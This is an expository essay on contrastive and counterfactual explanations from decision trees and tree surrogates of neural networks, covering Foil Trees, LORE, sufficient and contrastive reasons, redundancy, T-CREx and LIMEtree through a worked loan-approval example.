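| Path to a loan | Clerk aged 22: nodes | Changes | Distance | Clerk aged 26: nodes | Changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
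| Clerk, 25 or under, above 900 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Other job, 18 to 25 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Other job, over 25, at most 1500 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Over 25, above 1500 | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |

For the 22-year-old, every method includes the higher income in its answer. For the 26-year-old, they disagree. The Foil Trees rule selects the neighbouring leaf and returns "another job". LORE returns three paths, because a lower age, another job and an income above 1500 each falsify one condition. Bewley and Lawry's ranking settles on the lower age. (If the Foil Trees rule were applied to that leaf, it would return "25 or under, a clerk, and income above 900", and the last two conditions are already true.)

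Sokol and Flach had noticed that leaves can be far apart in a tree and still differ by a single feature, because distance in the tree depends on how the tests are arranged. Suppose the loan tree had the job test at its root. Clerks would then face the test at age 25, followed by an income test at 1500 if they are over 25 and at 900 otherwise. Everyone else would face only the test at age 17. This tree has five tests instead of six and gives every possible applicant the same output as the original. But the 26-year-old's leaf is now next to the one for clerks over 25 with incomes above 1500, so the Foil Trees rule would return "income above 1500" instead of "another job". Bewley and Lawry's ranking would still give the lower age, because rearranging the tests does not change which applicants get loans.

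This seems a strong reason to prefer distance in feature space when the aim is to describe what the model does with nearby inputs, since the number of nodes between leaves depends on how the model is written down.

Harvey, Feng and colleagues (*Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest*, 2025) also use the tree's tests without relying on the route between leaves. For a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, they find a known case with a sufficiently different output, draw a straight line to it from the input, and count the splits that the line crosses for each feature. In the loan tree, a line from the 26-year-old to an otherwise identical 25-year-old crosses only the split at age 25, while the route through the tree between the same two people passes through five nodes.

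### When the applicant has already changed

A threshold can mislead even when the closest counterfactual is correct. Suppose the 22-year-old clerk returns five years later, still a clerk but with an income of 1600, gets the loan, and asks what made the difference. The closest counterfactual for the earlier application was an income above 900. But "because your income rose above 900" would be a bad answer, since a 27-year-old clerk with an income of 1000 is refused.

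For such questions, Bewley and Lawry also draw the smallest box that contains both the proposed counterfactual and the later input, and accept the counterfactual only if every leaf the box touches has the new output. A box from age 22 and income 901 to age 27 and income 1600 fails because it includes 26-year-old clerks with incomes of 1000, who don't get loans. If the income at age 22 is just above 1500, the box contains only people who get loans, so the answer becomes "because your income rose above 1500". At the time, Bewley and Lawry had implemented this check for only two features, which is enough here because the job stayed the same.

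### Exact answers, including for oblique trees

Searching for the closest input with another output is hard for many models, because the output can change abruptly and the search can get stuck at an input that is only the closest in its own neighbourhood. Trees avoid this because they divide all inputs among a limited number of leaves. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show that one can solve the problem separately inside each foil leaf and then take the best result:

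minimum over foil leaves i of [minimum of E(x′, x) over inputs x′ in leaf i],

where E(x′, x) is the cost of changing x into x′. As they say themselves, the proof is obvious. Every possible counterfactual lies in some foil leaf, so this procedure cannot miss any.

Inside a box, the best value for each feature is the median of its original value x_f and the box's bounds l_f and u_f, which is equivalent to Bewley and Lawry's formula. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada prove that this holds whenever the total cost is a sum of per-feature costs, each convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) with a minimum of zero at the original value. Moving a feature further than the nearest bound then never reduces the cost. The computation required is proportional to the number of foil leaves times the number of features.

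They also claim that the answer is the same whether one minimises the sum of the absolute changes or the sum of their squares. This is true within a single leaf, but the choice between leaves can depend on the measure. Suppose a clerk is 40 and has an income of 600. With the ranges used before, raising the income to 1501 is a single change of 0.30. Lowering the age to 25 and raising the income to 901 are changes of 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.35 but give a Euclidean distance of 0.27. The sum of absolute changes is therefore smaller for the first option, but the sum of squares is smaller for the second.

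Oblique trees, whose tests combine several features, need more work because their leaves are not boxes. Suppose that a lender grants a loan when

0.05 × age + 0.002 × income > 3.

The numbers here are invented. The young clerk's total is 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.7, which is 0.3 short of the threshold. A higher income, a greater age, or some of each can make up the difference. Using the same ranges, the closest point in Euclidean distance is 1.2 years older with an income 120 higher. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes leaves age unchanged and raises income by 150. In both cases, the clerk needs slightly more to pass the threshold. Euclidean distance spreads the change over every feature in the test, which makes the explanation longer.

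An input must satisfy several such tests at once to reach a leaf several levels down. The leaf's region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides that need not line up with the axes, and no formula gives the best value for each feature separately. Finding the smallest change that reaches the leaf is a linear program if changes are measured by absolute value, and a convex quadratic program if they are squared. Ordinary software solves both exactly.

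For a categorical feature such as an applicant's job, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give each category its own variable, exactly one of which must be 1 and the rest 0. A solver that ignored this constraint might propose an applicant who is 0.6 a clerk and 0.4 a teacher. Rounding to "clerk" could then put the applicant back on the wrong side of a test. They observed such failures, so they use mixed-integer optimisation, which keeps the variables at 0 or 1. These problems can be very slow to solve, but data about people tends to include few enough categories for the method to work.

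On six datasets, the exact method took less than a second per explanation on average for oblique trees. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 features, it took 40 milliseconds with squared changes and 580 with absolute ones. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada fixed 47 percent of the features, the exact method still found a counterfactual for every image, but searching existing images for the closest one with the desired output failed because none qualified.

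They also tested Feature Tweaking, an earlier method whose inventors claimed it was optimal for a single tree with ordinary splits. On two of the datasets, it reached the desired output in only 28 and 22 percent of cases. Some of this may be due to rounding, since Feature Tweaking handles only numerical features. But even on datasets where it always reached the desired output, its answers were further from the original input than necessary, which contradicts the claim.

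Checking every foil leaf is quick for one tree of moderate size. For a random forest it can be impractical, because the overlapping boxes of many trees cut feature space into far more regions, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the forest. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) rewrite the forest as an equivalent set of boxes and group nearby boxes inside larger ones, in a structure called a KD-tree. A large box is never further from the applicant than anything inside it, so if it is further away than the best counterfactual found so far, the program can skip everything it contains.

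The result is still exact, but the average time to answer a question grows more slowly than the number of boxes. In tests on forests of 100 trees, Khouna and colleagues got answers in a few milliseconds to a fraction of a second, after a one-time preparation. Like Sokol and Flach, they do much of the work in advance, but they store the boxes rather than distances between leaves, so the answer accounts for the applicant's position within a leaf.

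### Path differences and the Difference Condition

Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the fact whose counterpart is missing on the side of the foil. The paths to any two leaves split at their lowest common ancestor, where the test has opposite results. These results are counterparts of this kind, so comparing two paths always gives at least one suitable difference.

Below that node, the paths go through different tests, so a condition on one may have no counterpart on the other. For example, "over 17" is on the other path, but the clerk's path has no test at 17. The clerk satisfies this condition anyway, so it can't help to explain the refusal. Keeping only falsified conditions removes it.

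But a falsified condition can lack a counterpart too. The 16-year-old shop assistant with an income of 500 would have got the loan as a clerk with an income above 900. That path requires both changes, so a counterfactual explanation that uses it has to include income. But the path that led to the refusal doesn't test income, so the low income did not cause the refusal. By Lipton's condition, it therefore can't explain why the loan was refused rather than granted.

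Sometimes both paths test the same feature but use different thresholds. The path to a loan for people over 25 requires an income above 1500, while the young clerk's path to refusal requires an income of at most 900. The condition "income above 1500" belongs in the counterfactual "if you had been over 25 with an income above 1500", but it does not explain the refusal on its own, because an income of 1000 would have been enough at the clerk's age.

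Whether job or age explains the 26-year-old clerk's refusal depends on which leaf it is compared with. The job test, which comes last before the refusal, explains the contrast with the neighbouring leaf, where people over 25 with the same income but other jobs get loans. The path for clerks aged 25 or under has the same job condition but ends in a loan, so the difference from that leaf is the applicant's age.

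## Redundant conditions, rival foils and impossible changes

The young clerk's path to refusal has three conditions: being 25 or under, being a clerk, and having an income of at most 900. The age condition makes no difference to the outcome. A clerk over 25 with an income of 800 follows the other branch of the tree, falls below its income threshold of 1500, and is also refused. A lender who reads out the whole path accurately reports the tests the tree applied, but the clerk may well conclude that being older would have helped.

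A condition on a path is redundant if the remaining conditions guarantee the output without it. In medicine, for example, an explanation that includes irrelevant symptoms could distract a doctor from the ones that determine the diagnosis.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses two definitions to make redundancy precise. Let κ(x) be the tree's output for an input x, v the applicant's values, and c = κ(v) the output the applicant received.

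- A set of features S is a sufficient reason (also called an abductive explanation) if κ(x) = c for every input x that has the same values as v on S, and no smaller set inside S has this property.
- A set of features C is a contrastive reason if κ(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that differs from v only on C, and no smaller set inside C has this property.

The first answers "why?" and the second answers "why not something else?" *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses the same two notions. It calls the full path the direct reason, which can contain redundant features, unlike a sufficient reason.

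For the young clerk, job and income together are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because a clerk with an income of 800 is refused at any age. No other pair is sufficient. With age and job fixed, the applicant would get the loan if the income were 901, and with age and income fixed, the applicant would get it if the job were teacher. Job alone and income alone are the two contrastive reasons. Age is not one, because changing only the age never gets this clerk a loan.

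One can also find these reasons from the falsified conditions on the four paths to a loan. They concern income on one path, job on another, age and job on a third, and age and income on the last. The contrastive reasons are the sets that contain no other set. These are income alone and job alone, because each of the larger sets contains one of them. A sufficient reason has to block all four paths, so it needs at least one feature from every set. Job and income together meet this requirement, and no single feature does.

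This is an instance of a general duality. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. To see why, suppose that fixing the features in S does not guarantee the output. Then some input agrees with v on S but gets a different output, so the features outside S include a contrastive reason, which shares no feature with S. Conversely, if S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason can change the output while S stays fixed.

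The 16-year-old shop assistant with an income of 500 would get the loan at 18, or as a clerk with an income above 900. The contrastive reasons are therefore age alone, and job together with income. A sufficient reason must include a feature from each, so the two sufficient reasons are age with job and age with income. The second is correct, because the tree rejects every 16-year-old with an income of 500, but the shop assistant's path never tests income. Izza and colleagues prefer reasons restricted to features on the path, because they think other features give little insight into why the tree assigns its output to inputs that follow that path. Lipton's Difference Condition led to the same conclusion about this applicant's income.

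A reason for one applicant can also differ from a reason for everyone on the same path. For example, a 30-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan on the path "over 25, income at most 1500, clerk". Age is redundant for this person, since 800 is too little at any age, but not for the path, because a younger clerk with an income of 1000 also satisfies "at most 1500" and gets the loan. The two kinds of reason can therefore use different features when a tree tests one number at several thresholds, though Izza and colleagues write that they differ only in where their conditions come from. Izza and colleagues favour reasons for whole paths, which give ranges instead of single values.

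### How common redundancy is

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) tests whether a condition is redundant by removing it from the path and checking whether every path to another output still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. The young clerk's age is redundant because the clerk's income rules out the two paths to a loan that require a higher income, and the clerk's job rules out the other two. The condition on job has to stay, because without it nothing rules out the path to a loan for people aged 18 to 25 with other jobs.

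Checking every condition against every path takes time that grows with the square of the tree's size, but the 2020 paper also gives a version that takes time proportional to the size. A program that removes each condition that passes the test, then continues with the rest, ends with a set it cannot reduce further, though this may not be the shortest sufficient reason. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

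Two of the loan tree's seven paths contain a redundant feature. One is the young clerk's, and the other is for people over 25 with other jobs and incomes of at most 1500, who would also get the loan with higher incomes. Here, rearranging the tree leaves no path with a redundant feature and gives every applicant the same output as before. The new tree tests the job first, then tests clerks' incomes at 900 and 1500, and tests a clerk's age only if the income lies between those figures. Everyone else faces only the test at age 17. The young clerk's path becomes "clerk, income at most 900".

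For some rules, no tree is free of redundant conditions, so even a better learning algorithm could not find one. Suppose a lender grants a loan to anyone who meets at least one of ten criteria. Whichever criterion the tree tests first, applicants who meet it get the loan, and the rest must be tested on the other nine. The same happens at each later test, so some path must contain nine failures followed by one success, although the success alone is sufficient for the loan. Izza and colleagues prove that this redundancy occurs for any number of criteria and in every tree that follows the rule exactly, including the smallest. They also argue that the functions for which a tree has no redundancy form a narrow class and will rarely turn up in practice.

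They measured redundancy in trees trained on 67 public datasets with two learning tools. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a tool meant to produce interpretable trees, and 46.9 percent in trees from ITI, an older tool. All 24 trees they list from textbooks, surveys and research papers had at least one redundant path. In trees from algorithms that search for optimal sparse trees, 55 to 75 percent of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions, two of which are enough for the prediction.

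These figures don't show how often a real person would get a redundant explanation. The redundant paths covered 20.1 percent of feature space on average for one tool and 37.7 percent for the other, but feature space includes every combination of values, however unlikely. Removing redundant features also shortens explanations only modestly in shallow trees. The Interpretable AI trees had a maximum depth of six, and on the datasets that Izza and colleagues report, redundant features made up between 17 and 45 percent of a redundant path on average. Explanations from deep trees can be shortened more. One path in a tree for thyroid data is 40 tests long, while its sufficient reasons have five or six features, although part of that gap may come from repeated tests of the same feature.

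Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their results seem a better argument against reading out the raw path, because removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree with one tool and 0.29 seconds with the other.

The repair has other drawbacks. A path can have many sufficient reasons (one ten-test path had 39), so someone has to choose among them. The shorter statement also omits tests the tree made, including the one on the clerk's age, so an auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses age at all needs the full path.

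### Choosing among rival answers

The young clerk's two contrastive reasons are equally small, and if a program returns only one, the clerk doesn't see the other. If the program breaks ties at random, as the method of Stepin and colleagues does, two identical applicants can get different explanations. A lender could also choose whichever reason suits it. It could always cite income, truthfully, and never tell clerks that it treats them less favourably than other people.

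Returning every contrastive explanation quickly becomes impractical. PyXAI is a Python library that explains tree-based models. Its documentation page *Contrastive Reasons* includes a 584-node tree trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. For a single defendant, the library finds 14 contrastive reasons and returns them in order of size.

Size is one criterion, and there are others. Suppose the lender's records show the following for the four paths to a loan (the last two columns are invented):

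| Path to a loan | What differs for the young clerk | Past applicants | Tree was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 25 or under, above 900 | income | 10 | 70% |
| Other job, 18 to 25 | job | 60 | 80% |
| Other job, over 25, at most 1500 | age and job | 300 | 85% |
| Over 25, above 1500 | age and income | 200 | 95% |

The first two paths tie on length. Choosing the leaf with the most past applicants gives the third path, and choosing the most accurate leaf gives the fourth. The third and fourth paths both require a 22-year-old to be over 25, which is unnecessary because a different job or a high enough income would suffice. They therefore fail Fernández-Loría and colleagues' requirement that a counterfactual contain no unnecessary changes.

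Van der Waa and colleagues accept longer explanations in exchange for more accurate leaves because they want explanations to be both accurate and fairly general. This makes sense for their surrogate trees, since a leaf with many errors is a poor guide to the model that the tree imitates. But when the tree itself is the model, everyone who reaches the first leaf gets the loan, even if the tree is often wrong about who will repay. Low accuracy then suggests only that the lender may change the rule the next time it trains the tree, which is a weaker reason to give the clerk extra conditions. A count of past applicants is useful in another way, because it shows that people like the one in the counterfactual exist.

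Another option is for the program to return a few diverse answers, each changing different features. For the young clerk, one answer would be a higher income and another would be a different job. This gives the clerk a choice but also more to read, and someone has to decide how many answers to give and how different they must be.

Looking for diverse explanations can find an answer that a search for the fewest changes would miss. For the 16-year-old shop assistant, a search for the fewest changes returns only a greater age. The other contrastive reason, becoming a clerk with an income above 900, requires two changes, so that search leaves it out, but it is the only one of the two that the applicant could act on this year.

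When the user names no foil, van der Waa and colleagues use the model's second most likely output. They concede that the user may have had another foil in mind, and suggest either asking the user or learning from feedback which foil people want in which situation.

### Changes that nobody can make

The closest counterfactual for the 26-year-old clerk was to be a year younger. Guidotti and colleagues themselves note that for someone aged 26, "25 or under" looks closer than "over 30", even though people cannot lower their age. They also count race and gender as features that a person can't change, and they suggest adding knowledge about the features to the measure that picks the counterfactual.

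The simplest repair is to rule out changes to certain features. The remaining counterfactuals may require larger changes, and sometimes there will be none left. This repair can also hide what a decision depends on. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS data in which a defendant is labelled "high risk" if they are 39 or younger, African-American and a recidivist. The two counterfactuals are an age above 40 and being Native American. Neither is useful as advice, but the second reveals that the label depends on race, which a defendant would need to know to challenge it. So it seems better to filter out such counterfactuals only when the aim is to advise people, not when it is to let them contest a decision.

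A blanket ban is also too crude for age, because age rises by itself. The shop assistant will be 18 in two years. A rule that lets age increase but not decrease would keep that answer and remove the one that requires the 26-year-old to be younger.

Some changes are possible separately but not together. Logic-based methods often turn the tests in a tree into yes-or-no variables, as *Why this and not that?* (2025) does with trees trained on three real datasets. In PyXAI's COMPAS example, 11 features become 53 variables. For the loan tree, "income at most 900" and "income at most 1500" would become separate variables. A program that treated them as independent could propose an income that is both at most 900 and above 1500. The COMPAS data has the same problem before any conversion, because "above 45" and "below 25" are separate columns, and so are several ethnic groups. The definition of a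 contrastive reason doesn't by itself exclude a defendant who is both above 45 and below 25.

Domain rules exclude such inputs. One rule for the loan tree would be "if income is at most 900, it is at most 1500". Izza and colleagues rewrite the search for a sufficient reason as logical clauses, to which one can add domain rules. The search stays fast if the rules are Horn clauses, which contain at most one statement that is not negated. "Nobody is both above 45 and below 25" is a Horn clause, but "everyone belongs to at least one of these five groups" is not, so the search is no longer guaranteed to be fast if that rule is added.

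Adding a rule can change the reasons themselves. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from adults. The sufficient reason for giving a loan to a 22-year-old teacher then shrinks from age and job to job alone, because the tree grants a loan to every adult who isn't a clerk. The shorter reason is an improvement, but a mistaken rule can do harm. If someone adds the rule that clerks never earn more than 900, a higher income is no longer among the young clerk's contrastive reasons, and the only remaining advice is to change jobs. If a few clerks do earn 950, the explanation omits a real way to get the loan. Someone has to write these rules and keep them correct, and an applicant who sees only the result can't notice an error.

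### Changing an input and acting in the world

Izza and colleagues point out that one can also treat a contrastive reason as the answer to "How could the features change so that the output changes?" Researchers call this actionable recourse, and it requires information that the tree does not contain.

A counterfactual compares two application forms that differ in one or more entries. Acting on it takes time and may affect other entries. Suppose the young clerk is told that an income above 900 would have been enough, and takes four years to get the raise. The clerk is now 26, and the income threshold at that age is 1500. The counterfactual was correct about the form submitted at 22, but following it did not lead to a loan.

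Side effects can also help. If the raise comes with a promotion out of clerical work, the tree grants the loan at any income. The clerk might even get the loan by persuading the employer to replace "clerk" with "administrator" in the job title, which would change the input and the output without making the clerk any more likely to repay.

To advise someone on what to do, a program would need information about how the features affect one another and how long each change takes. The structural causal models that Miller used for contrastive questions could represent the effects between features. But the equations in such a model can't come from the tree, which records only which combinations of age, job and income lead to a loan. Someone has to get them from elsewhere, and if they are wrong, the advice can fail even though the counterfactual is true of the tree. Even correct equations don't help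 if the lender has replaced the tree by the time the clerk applies again.

### With everything else the same

A counterfactual holds for one person with all the other features fixed. Sokol and Flach warn that readers often overlook this limit because they tend to overgeneralise. They suggest stating the conditions under which a counterfactual holds. In their example, an applicant who earned £10,000 more would get a loan "provided you do not change your mortgage and keep the same job."

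For the young clerk, a program could take these conditions from the path to the loan, which gives "if your income were above 900, you would get the loan, provided you are 25 or under and a clerk". This is true, but the condition on the job is unnecessary for this applicant. The program can find which conditions matter by computing a sufficient reason for the altered applicant, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 901. The only sufficient reason is age and income together. The tree grants a loan to anyone aged 18 to 25 with an income above 900, whatever their job.

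So the clerk needs to hear only one condition: with an income above 900 you would get the loan, provided you apply before you turn 26. Although age was redundant in explaining the refusal, the condition is worth stating because the loan depends on it and the clerk will eventually break it just by waiting. Including it makes the sentence longer than the bare counterfactual, and the program has to do some extra work to find the age range, because a sufficient reason for one applicant gives only the value 22.

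## Building a tree that imitates a network

So far, the lender has used the loan tree. Suppose it instead uses a neural network whose output for young clerks changes from a refusal to a loan at an income of 1100. A tree can still help answer the young clerk's question, but someone must first build it from the network's outputs.

The idea goes back to the 1990s. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that grew a decision tree by putting inputs to a trained network and learning from its outputs. When too few cases reached a node to choose a good test there, TREPAN generated more and ran the network on those too. Its nodes could hold what State and colleagues call m-of-n conditions, such as "at least two of these three: over 25, not a clerk, income above 1500". Most later methods use simpler tests but follow similar steps:

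1. Choose or generate a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and use its output as the label.
3. If nearby inputs should count for more, give each input a weight.
4. Grow a tree on the labelled inputs.
5. Compare the applicant's path with a path to the foil.

The tree only has to copy the network, so the records of who repaid their loans aren't used. Step 5 is the same as when the tree is the model. Step 1 probably matters most, because the tree can learn where the network's output changes only if there are inputs on both sides of the change.

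The weights affect how the tree grows. The algorithm that grows it chooses tests that split the inputs into groups whose members nearly all have the same label. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group's labels are, is 2p(1 − p) for two labels, where p is the share of inputs with one of the labels. With weights, p becomes a share of the total weight. For example, a group might contain three refused applicants close to the young clerk, each with a weight of 1, and one distant applicant who gets a loan, with a weight of 0.2. Without weights, p is 1/4 and the impurity is 0.375. With them, p is 0.2/3.2 and the impurity is about 0.12. Separating the distant applicant from the others then lowers the impurity only slightly, so the tree may have no leaf for a loan in that region.

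### Finding inputs near the applicant

Foil Trees leaves the choice of inputs open. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest sampling them from existing data, a normal distribution, or each feature's separate distribution. They then weight the inputs by similarity to the case being explained. Drawing each feature separately can create applicants who don't exist, such as a 17-year-old with an income of 3000. The network still produces an output for this applicant, and the tree may use some of its tests to reproduce that output.

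Random sampling can also produce very few inputs with the other output. LORE avoids this by running two searches, one for nearby inputs with the applicant's own output and one for nearby inputs with a different output. Both use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes a population of candidates at random and keeps those with the highest scores. For an applicant x and a candidate z, Guidotti and colleagues define the two scores, or fitness functions, as

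fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here b is the network, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last term stops the search from simply returning the applicant. With invented distances, some 22-year-old clerks would score as follows:

| Candidate's income | Distance | Network's output | fitness₌ | fitness≠ |
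|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (the applicant) | 0 | refuse | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 850 | 0.01 | refuse | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 1150 | 0.05 | grant | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 2000 | 0.20 | grant | 0.80 | 1.80 |

A candidate with the target output always scores at least 1, and any other candidate scores less than 1. Distance therefore ranks only candidates with the same output.

Each search starts with 500 copies of the applicant and runs for ten generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects the best candidates, swaps the values of two features between some pairs, and replaces some values with others drawn from the data. The first differences come from the replacements, because swapping values between identical candidates changes nothing. LORE then trains an ordinary decision tree on the combined results of the two searches. It doesn't need to weight these results, because the search already favours nearby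 inputs.

Despite their similar formulas, the two searches favor inputs in different places. The best candidates for fitness≠ lie just past the nearest point where the network's output changes, while those for fitness₌ lie next to the applicant, however far away that point is. In an extreme case, all the refused clerks would have incomes close to 800 and all the accepted ones would have incomes just above 1100. Any threshold between these groups would give the tree perfect fidelity on these inputs, but if the tree put its threshold halfway, at about 950, the network would still refuse a clerk who followed the tree's advice. The random replacements make such a clean gap less likely. In a two-feature example that Guidotti and colleagues plot, the genetic search puts more inputs near the boundary than uniform sampling does.

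In 2018 they tested LORE on a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine, using datasets on incomes, criminal defendants and German credit. Trees trained on the genetic neighbourhoods had an average fidelity of 0.993. Trees trained on only the 100 test cases closest to the applicant averaged 0.855, and adding random cases raised this to 0.904. Duplicating some of these cases so that both outputs were equally common gave 0.965, which suggests that much of LORE's advantage comes from balancing the outputs and not from the genetic search.

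The local trees also imitated the network more closely than a single global tree did. On the German credit data, fidelity was 0.988 for the local trees and 0.571 for the global one, and on the defendant data it was 0.992 and 0.935. This is partly because a local tree only has to copy the network in a small region.

All of these figures measure a tree on the same inputs it was trained on, and each sampling method produces different inputs, so a method could score higher just by generating inputs that are easy to separate. Guidotti and colleagues also compared the tree and the model only on inputs covered by the counterfactual rules. There LORE's average agreement was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.40. This was still the highest of the five sampling methods, but an overall fidelity of 0.993 does not show the weaker agreement in this region, which is the one a counterfactual depends on.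 Their separate check on individual altered inputs gave an even lower figure.

### The Foil Trees results and a puzzling flower

In a 2018 study using datasets on iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease, Van der Waa and colleagues measured fidelity on held-out test data, which is a stricter test in one respect. They report fidelity as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs the tree labels as the foil that the model labels the same way, and recall is the share of the model's foil inputs that the tree also labels as the foil. The average score was 0.93. For the neural networks alone, it was 0.87 on the iris data, 0.99 on diabetes and 0.92 on heart disease.

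None of their measures involved making the suggested changes and rerunning the original model. The study therefore shows that the trees copied the models fairly well and gave short answers (1.33 conditions on average), but not that the answers were true of the models.

The diabetes results also look suspicious. All four models scored a perfect 1.00 against the true labels, and the paper reports nine features, while the usual version of this dataset has eight plus a column that records whether the person has diabetes. If that column was among the inputs by mistake, a single test on it would reproduce the label. This would also fit the average of just under one condition per explanation for three of the models. It is only a guess, but it is a reason not to rely much on these figures.

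The one explanation printed in the paper has a clearer problem. A model labels an iris as setosa, and the user asks why it isn't versicolor. The answer given is that the petals should be narrower (at most 0.8 cm) and the sepals wider (above 3.3 cm). But in the standard iris data, setosa petals are 0.1 to 0.6 cm wide and versicolor petals are 1.0 to 1.8 cm wide. A setosa therefore already meets the petal condition, and it would need wider petals to resemble a versicolor.

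The other condition is backwards too, since setosas usually have wider sepals than versicolors, and only one of the 50 versicolors exceeds 3.3 cm. Both conditions make sense as an answer to the opposite question, why a versicolor isn't a setosa, so the most likely explanation is that the fact and foil were swapped somewhere. The swap wouldn't change the fidelity or the average length. Running the model on a flower with the suggested measurements would probably have exposed it.

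### Getting the same answer twice

Because LORE generates its inputs at random, it can produce different trees for the same applicant. Guidotti and colleagues measured this by explaining each case ten times and comparing which features appeared in the rules for the original output. They divided the number of features that two rules shared by the number of distinct features in the two rules combined. For neural networks, the average was 0.69 on the credit data, 0.83 on the data about defendants and 0.81 on the income data. LORE was more consistent than Anchor, another rule-based method, which scored 0.53, 0.79 and 0.65, but the features in its rules still varied between runs.

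In 2024, Guidotti and several of the same colleagues published a more stable version. It generates several neighbourhoods for the same case, trains a tree on each, and merges the trees into one, from which it extracts the rules. An unusual sample in one neighbourhood then affects the result less. The new version also restricts the counterfactual rules to changes that a person could make. However, merging the trees doesn't help if all the neighbourhoods miss the same part of the network's behaviour.

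Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, take a different approach. Their method, T-CREx, builds its tree (or, optionally, several) once and uses it for everyone. The inputs are real cases labelled with the model's outputs, so it doesn't ask about 17-year-olds with incomes of 3000 unless there are some. Every node becomes a candidate rule, including those partway down the tree. A tree with 37 leaves has 36 other nodes, and so gives 73 candidates. T-CREx keeps a rule if it meets two conditions:

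- It covers at least a minimum share of the cases. Bewley and colleagues call the share it covers its feasibility.
- Among the cases it covers, the model gives the desired output in at least a share τ, such as 0.9. They call this the rule's accuracy.

If two such rules are nested, T-CREx drops the smaller one. For each applicant, it then picks the rule that minimizes the number of features that have to change minus the rule's feasibility. Since feasibility can't exceed 1, T-CREx picks a rule with fewer changes first and normally uses feasibility only to break ties. In certain regions the same rule is best for every applicant, so T-CREx grows a second tree that describes these regions. Bewley and colleagues call the descriptions metarules. T-CREx can then find an applicant's counterfactual just by following a path down the second tree.

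An internal node has fewer conditions than the leaves below it, so its rule is shorter, but averaging over a larger group can hide exceptions. Suppose the lender has 700 past applicants, of whom 540 were over 25. The network granted loans to 500 of these and refused the other 40, all clerks with incomes of at most 1500. The rule "over 25" is then 93 percent accurate, so it passes with τ at 0.9. It covers 77 percent of applicants, so its cost is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. The rule "another job, aged 18 to 25" is always right, but it covers only 60 past applicants, so its cost is 0.91. T-CREx's explanation to the young clerk would therefore be that being over 25 would have been enough. This is true for most people over 25 but false for a clerk with an income of 800, who would still be refused.

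Raising τ to 0.95 rules out "over 25", and the answer becomes "another job", still with no mention of a higher income. If only ten of the 700 applicants were young clerks with incomes high enough to get a loan, they made up 1.4 percent of the total. Bewley and colleagues set the minimum share at 2 percent in their main tests, so the tree would not have a separate leaf for these clerks.

Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with LORE and two other rule-based methods on nine datasets. With τ at 0.99, its rules were the most accurate on eight of them, and with τ at 0.9, they covered the most cases on all nine. T-CREx took less than five seconds to explain all the test cases in the experiment. Using more trees made it slower without making its rules consistently more accurate, so Bewley and colleagues recommend starting with a single tree. The main tests used XGBoost models, which add up the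 outputs of many small trees, but the researchers report similar results for a neural network. T-CREx can return a rule that requires someone to be younger, because it has no way to exclude changes that people can't make.

### More than two outputs

Foil Trees trains its tree only to recognise the foil, so the method is asymmetric, as van der Waa and colleagues note. The question "Why a refusal and not a loan?" produces a tree that recognises loans, while "Why a loan and not a refusal?" produces one that recognises refusals, and the two trees may use different tests.

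The trees can contradict each other when the network has three possible outputs. Suppose the bank can also refer an application to a loan officer. One tree might give "income above 1000" as the condition for a loan, and another "income above 950" as the condition for referral. A clerk with an income of 1050 would satisfy both, although the network gives each application only one output.

LIMEtree, which Sokol and Flach published in its final form in 2025, avoids this with a regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers instead of labels. Each leaf holds the estimated probabilities of several outputs, such as 0.5 for a refusal, 0.3 for an officer and 0.2 for a loan. All the explanations come from the same set of tests, so each region has one set of probabilities and the contradiction can't arise. The probabilities also distinguish between cases that have the same label. A network that gives a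 refusal a probability of 0.51 is much closer to changing its output than one that gives it 0.99. The explanations can still be false, though consistent with each other, if the shared tree is wrong about the network.

### Text and images

The methods described so far need features that mean something to a person. A network receives an image as a grid of brightness values, so a tree trained on these could only give answers like "if pixel 312 had been darker than 0.4", which don't help a person understand why a picture wasn't labelled "spider". Text has a similar problem, because a language model turns words into long lists of numbers that individually mean nothing to the reader.

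A surrogate for images or text therefore needs a second, human-readable description of the input. For an image, the features might be whether each of a dozen patches is visible or greyed out, and for text, whether each word is present or deleted. Every combination of feature values must correspond to an actual image or sentence so that the network can label it. LIMEtree does this for images. Its tree tests whether patches are visible, so a counterfactual might be "with this patch hidden, the label would have been different".

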